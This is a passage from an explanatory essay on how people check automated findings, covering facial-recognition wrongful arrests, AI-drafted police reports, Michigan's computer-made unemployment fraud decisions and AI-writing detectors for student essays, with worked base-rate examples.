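Some rules of this sort already exist or have been proposed. Montana forbids police to run a face search on a sketch. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 would let officers search databases of identified people only after obtaining an order. Both restrict searches, which would reduce the number of wrong candidates, but neither prevents an investigator from accepting a wrong candidate from a permitted search. Detroit's settlement addresses that mistake more directly by requiring independent evidence before a lineup and again before an arrest.

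The required check has to be specific. "Further investigation" is too vague, because a second opinion on the face would satisfy it. The cases in the table suggest checking instead where the person was at the time of the crime, and whether anything about their body, such as height, tattoos or pregnancy, conflicts with the footage or the witness's description. A Washington Post investigation of eight wrongful arrests, cited by Tom's Hardware, found that police had skipped basic steps in every one, such as checking alibis or comparing physical descriptions.

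The right check is easy to name once the truth is known, but another case might need a different one. Some innocent people have no alibi and no tattoos to distinguish them from the culprit. A mandatory check could also keep police from acting against a guilty suspect for weeks while they wait for evidence, so a force would need an exception for emergencies.

Officers can also get past a locked step by typing "checked" into the box. The system works better if they have to attach the record itself, such as a timesheet or a note of whom they called, and if a supervisor reads it. Even a false entry leaves more evidence than an ignored warning, because it shows who claimed to have checked and when.

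The same record could go to the judge with the warrant application. The judge in Reid's case would then have seen that the "credible source" was a face search and that nobody had recorded where Reid was.

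## How are claims about acts, rather than faces, checked?

A face search can correctly identify the person in a photo and still lead police to arrest someone innocent. In a Jacksonville, Florida, case that local journalists reported in September and October 2026, a man on the dating app Skout tried to arrange a meeting with an undercover officer he thought was a 13-year-old girl. His account sent two photos of a man's face. The sheriff's office searched Florida's shared face database with them, got a candidate and arrested him. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that the account belonged to a known sex offender, who had copied both photos from the arrested man's Facebook page.

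The arrested man, a 38-year-old assistant manager at a supermarket, lost his job, and a court ordered him to live apart from his two children. The case cost him $45,000, according to *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026). The lead officer relied on AI "to jump to a conclusion instead of fully investigating the crime", according to *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026). Prosecutors did not put her on their list of officers with doubtful credibility, because they generally reserve it for dishonesty and arrests, not mistakes. A defence lawyer in her next case therefore won't learn about this one from the list.

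A better check of the face would not have helped him, because the man in the photos was the man in the database. A skilled examiner who never saw the score should have said "same", and a second examiner working blind should have agreed.

### The links between a face and an act

To get from the photos to the crime, the police needed several more facts:

| Link | In the Jacksonville case | What could test it |
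|---|---|---|
| Whose face, voice or account is it? | The face was the arrested man's, but the account was not | The phone number or email address behind the account |
| Was that person present, or in control? | He did not control the account | The internet addresses used to log in |
| Did that person do the act? | Somebody else wrote the messages | The messages on the sender's phone |
| What else could explain the record? | The offender had copied the photos | A web search for the same photos |

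The face search answered half of the first question. Footage from a shop camera often helps an investigator more, because it may show the face and the theft within the same few seconds. A profile photo shows only that somebody had a copy of the picture. A voice recording has a similar weakness now that software can imitate a particular speaker.

A chain like this can't be stronger than its weakest link. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the face match has a 95 percent chance of being right, and that 70 percent of men who approach children online use their own photos:

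0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67

A perfect face match would raise the result only to 0.70. The investigator would learn far more from the login records. The invented 70 percent may also be too high, since a man who approaches children has an obvious reason to hide his face.

The arrest of Jalil Richardson, also in Jacksonville, may have involved the same problem. Biometric Update cites a local television report that the seller of the stolen car used a fake Georgia identity card, and that a deputy used face recognition to compare it with surveillance footage. It is unclear whether the card carried Richardson's photo. If it did, the software may have correctly identified him as the man pictured on the card, while the police wrongly concluded that he was the one using it.

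### Police reports drafted by software

A police report consists largely of claims about who did what, such as who threatened whom and who had the knife. Some American forces now use software that drafts the report from an officer's body-worn camera recording. Axon, the company that makes Tasers, launched one such product, Draft One, in 2024. The digital rights group EFF investigated Draft One in 2025 and reported that it uses a variant of ChatGPT and works only from the recorded speech, not the video.

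This kind of software first transcribes the sound, and a language model then turns the transcript into a narrative. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested speech recognition on body-camera footage and found that it worked well on routine traffic stops but repeated phrases or missed important details in chaotic scenes. The ACLU (2024) warns that both the speech recognition and the language model can make things up, and that their errors can compound.

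Suppose an officer is called to a fight between two brothers, who both talk at once. One of them shouts "I hit him first." If the software attributes that line to the other brother, the draft will record a confession from the wrong man. If the officer then shouts "Stop reaching for it!" at one brother, the draft may state that this brother reached for something, although the video shows his hands at his sides. If a brother silently puts down a knife, the draft will probably leave that out, because nobody mentioned it.

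The best-known mistake so far is much easier to spot than the confession attributed to the wrong brother, which looks like any other sentence in a police report. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted report said an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because the camera had recorded a film playing in the background. Particle News' *Utah police press on with AI report trials after frog gaffe* reports that the force continued its trial but added oversight.

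### What the officer has to compare

Axon relies mainly on the officer to catch such mistakes. Officers must review the draft report, fill in missing information and sign to confirm that it is accurate. The draft has bracketed gaps where officers are encouraged to add details, but EFF points out that they can quickly delete the gaps. Police Magazine says that Axon adjusted the language model to prevent speculation, and that the signed report then goes through another round of human review.

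Preventing speculation doesn't help much if the transcript is wrong, because a faithful summary of it will be wrong too. The next reviewer, such as a supervisor, wasn't at the scene and would have to watch the footage to notice that the transcript attributes the confession to the wrong brother.

The officer is in a much better position than someone who reviews face matches, because she was there and has a video of what happened. But checking a draft properly against a 40-minute recording takes about 40 minutes, which could use up the time the software was supposed to save, so it is tempting to check it from memory instead. If she reads the draft before recalling the events herself, it may also influence what she remembers. And she may have little reason to question a draft that turns her shouted commands into facts about the suspect.

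It is harder to find evidence of how many errors officers catch. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites a randomised trial of a tool that drafts reports from body-camera audio, which found no change in how long officers took to complete them. Officers may have spent the time they saved on careful checking, or the drafts may have needed so much rewriting that they saved no time, and the trial's result on time can't show which. A sergeant in Heber City says that such tools save him six to eight hours a week, but a randomised trial is better evidence than one user's estimate. Even for a staged traffic stop in Heber City, the draft needed substantial editing.

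Developers tend to report users' satisfaction rather than errors. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a similar system that 326 police agencies are trialling and calls the initial feedback promising, but officers can like a tool without noticing its mistakes. *From Weapons to Events* mentions two American police departments that routinely used software to analyse body-camera audio without anyone assessing the software's accuracy.

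Officers do notice some errors. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes emails from police in an Indiana town about Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in names and addresses on forms. One officer complained that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because he had to make so many corrections. The software got names and car plates wrong even when someone had stated them clearly in the footage. Techdirt argues that if Form One can't do this, there is little reason to trust Draft One to describe a whole incident. That doesn't quite follow, since the two products do different jobs, and a few emails from one town can't give an error rate. Officers may also be much worse at noticing that a sentence attributes an act to the wrong person than at catching a wrong car plate, which they can check in seconds.

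### Keeping the first draft

EFF concluded there was "no meaningful way to audit Draft One usage". Axon replied in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* that it logs every use of the software, and that police have always saved only the final report. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) also has sections on audit trails and logs.

Both sides can be right, because a log can show that the software produced a draft on a certain date without showing what the draft contained. If the final report names the wrong brother, nobody can tell without the draft whether the software made the mistake and the officer missed it, or the officer introduced it herself. The comparison with traditional reports is also weaker than it sounds, because an early draft the officer wrote herself shows only how she changed her own account, while a draft written by software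 is the only record of what she was supposed to check.

California's S.B. 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the final report. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. A 2025 Utah law also requires disclosure and a statement that the author has checked the report for accuracy.

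An officer can sign a report without checking anything, so the signature has the same weakness as a notice on a face search report. Keeping the draft is more useful. When officers submit drafts about chaotic fights almost unchanged, a supervisor could compare a sample of those reports with the footage to estimate how many errors get through, and a defence lawyer could ask about a particular sentence. An almost unchanged draft doesn't prove that the officer was careless, because the draft may have been good.

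### Michigan's fraud findings

Records of pay and benefits are often easier to check than a noisy video. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether unemployment claimants had committed fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state charged penalties of up to four times the amount and collected the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

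The state later went back over these cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the results for cases that the computer had decided alone. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for about half of the 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement:

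| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Fraud finding upheld | 1,462 | 7,582 |
| Fraud finding overturned | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share overturned | 93.5% | 47.5% |

The Associated Press (2017) reports that about 44 percent of the staff cases were overturned, but the agency's own counts give 47.5 percent. By August 2017, the state had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people were penalized and did not appeal. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 percent, according to WKAR (2017). In July 2017, the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

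Human involvement may explain some of the halving of the error rate in the table, but the state did not assign cases to staff at random, and "some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a proper investigation to a few minutes of paperwork. The difference is also large enough to raise doubts. The odds that a finding was upheld were about 0.07 for the computer alone and 1.1 with staff involved, about 16 times as high. The untrained face reviewers in the earlier example multiplied the odds that a match was right by about three. Checking records may be easier than comparing faces, but the staff probably also had stronger cases to begin with.

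The reviewers weren't blind either. By May 2017 everyone at the agency must have known about the 93 percent figure, which could have made them more willing to overturn the remaining findings. The true error rate in the staff cases might be somewhat lower than 47.5 percent, but it would have to be far lower to be acceptable for an accusation of fraud.

### How staff could miss a false fraud finding

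The agency gave one main reason for the reversals in the staff cases. In 72 percent of them, it had originally averaged quarterly wage information. An invented example shows why this can go wrong. A woman earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Her employer reports total wages of $6,500. Spread over the whole quarter, that is:

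$6,500 / 13 = $500 a week

She now appears to have earned $500 in every week in which she told the state she had no work. An employee who checks the computer's finding against the averaged wages will see the same contradiction and confirm it. He makes the same mistake as the officers who compared Alvi Choudhury's face with the suspect's after the software had done so. To catch the error, he has to ask her or her employer for pay slips that show which weeks she was paid for.

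Some of the underlying data may also have been wrong. Government Technology reports suspicions that the agency damaged records when it moved them from a 30-year-old mainframe. Officials would neither confirm nor deny this. If records were damaged, an employee who carefully checked a finding against the agency's database could still be misled.

Even correct records wouldn't show fraud by themselves, because fraud means deliberately misleading the state. The records can establish that the agency paid too much, but they rarely show what the person intended. A mismatch between two numbers could also come from an employer's typing error or a confusing form.

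The accused person is often the best reviewer in such a case, because she has the pay slips and knows when she worked. But she can only help if she understands the accusation, and a vague letter makes it harder for her to send the document that would clear her. A 2016 state audit found that the agency needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

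In August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing fraud decisions by computer alone and required staff to make each one. A court settlement later made the new practices binding, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Claims then surged during the pandemic. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site run by a think tank, cites a later audit that counted 300,000 fraud referrals between January 2020 and December 2022. Staff had closed nearly all of them after a manual review, but that doesn't show how many they decided correctly. The agency also had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80 percent of them. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, but honest people were probably waiting for money too.

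### Did a student write this essay?

A teacher who suspects that a student used a chatbot often has only the essay and perhaps a score from a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Like a face match score, the detector's score measures resemblance, here to chatbot prose, and not the probability that the student cheated. The police can look for a thief's fingerprints, but a finished essay may contain no trace of how it was written.

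AI-writing detectors have improved, so older results are a poor guide to the best ones. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by people taking an English test for non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent as AI-written. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas found that the best commercial detector they tested had error rates close to zero, while an open-source one did far worse. A teacher therefore needs to know which detector produced a score and whether anyone has tested it on writing like her students'.

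Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations if few students cheat. Suppose that a detector catches 90 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 essays:

100 written by AI: 90 flagged correctly, 9 students wrongly flagged

10 written by AI: 9 flagged correctly, about 10 students wrongly flagged

In the second case, more than half of the flagged students are innocent, although the detector is just as good.

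People's ability to judge authorship varies widely. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, hired people to judge 300 non-fiction articles in English, half of them AI-written. Those who rarely used chatbots did about as well as guessing. But when five people who often used them for writing voted on each article, the majority was wrong about only one of the 300. Their majority vote was more accurate than most of the automatic detectors in the study, even when software had disguised the AI's style. The five had no special training or feedback. They looked for words that chatbots overuse, but also noticed how formal, original or clear the writing was.

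This is much better than untrained people do with strangers' faces, and it shows that the task isn't hopeless. But one teacher may not do as well, because the vote combined five people who were good at the task, while a teacher usually decides alone. Fleckenstein and colleagues (2024) found in *Do teachers spot AI?* that neither new nor experienced teachers could reliably tell ChatGPT's texts from students' essays, and that the teachers were overconfident.

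The human articles in Russell and colleagues' study were also published journalism, whereas a weak or nervous student may write in stock phrases that look like a chatbot's. With only about 150 human articles, the false positive rate could be as high as roughly 4 percent even with one error or none. At that rate, a university that judged tens of thousands of honest essays a year would accuse many innocent students.

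A teacher can look for evidence outside the finished text. Some word processors keep a version history, which shows whether the essay grew over several days or appeared in one paste. But a student might have pasted their own work from another program, or typed out a chatbot's answer by hand. The teacher can also ask the student to explain the argument. Being unable to explain it is a reason for concern, but a student who wrote every word may freeze under questioning, and one who used a chatbot may have studied its answer. Several such pieces of evidence together may justify a conclusion. Combining the detector's score with the teacher's impression of the style gives much weaker support, because both are based on the same prose.

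She also has to decide what the student is accused of doing. He may have asked a chatbot for ideas, had it correct his grammar, or submitted its essay as his own. If the rules allow grammar correction, a detector can be right that AI shaped the sentences while the accusation of cheating is wrong. As with the Jacksonville problem, the finding about the material is then correct but the conclusion about the person is wrong.

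### What carries over from face review

The same arithmetic of false accusations applies whether a system checks faces, benefit claims or essays. Looking at the same evidence a second time is also a weak check in all three cases.

Seeing the system's answer swayed people in experiments with faces, X-rays and nutrition advice, so it probably also sways officers given a fluent draft and teachers given a detector's score, though this is less certain. The size of the effect could be quite different. A face reviewer chooses between "same" and "different", while an officer has to notice one wrong sentence in two pages of mostly correct ones, which may be harder. But the officer also has her own memory and a recording, and an employee with the right pay slips can sometimes settle the question.

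The percentages therefore shouldn't carry over between tasks. Untrained people rejected 79 percent of the most convincing wrong face matches, but a police force can't use that figure to estimate how many misassigned quotations its officers will catch. We also can't assume that people who are good at one of these tasks will be good at another, since Russell and colleagues' best judges had experience with chatbots, while super-recognisers have a talent for faces.

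For the same reason, an agency shouldn't assume that judging first will help. In the face matching experiment, people who judged first caught fewer of the software's errors, but an officer who writes down the main events before reading the draft would at least preserve her own account of them. A police force could test this in training by giving officers recordings of staged incidents with drafts that contain planted errors, asking a random half to write their notes first, and counting how many errors each group finds. Some of the errors should be detectable only by replaying the video, to show whether any officers replay it.
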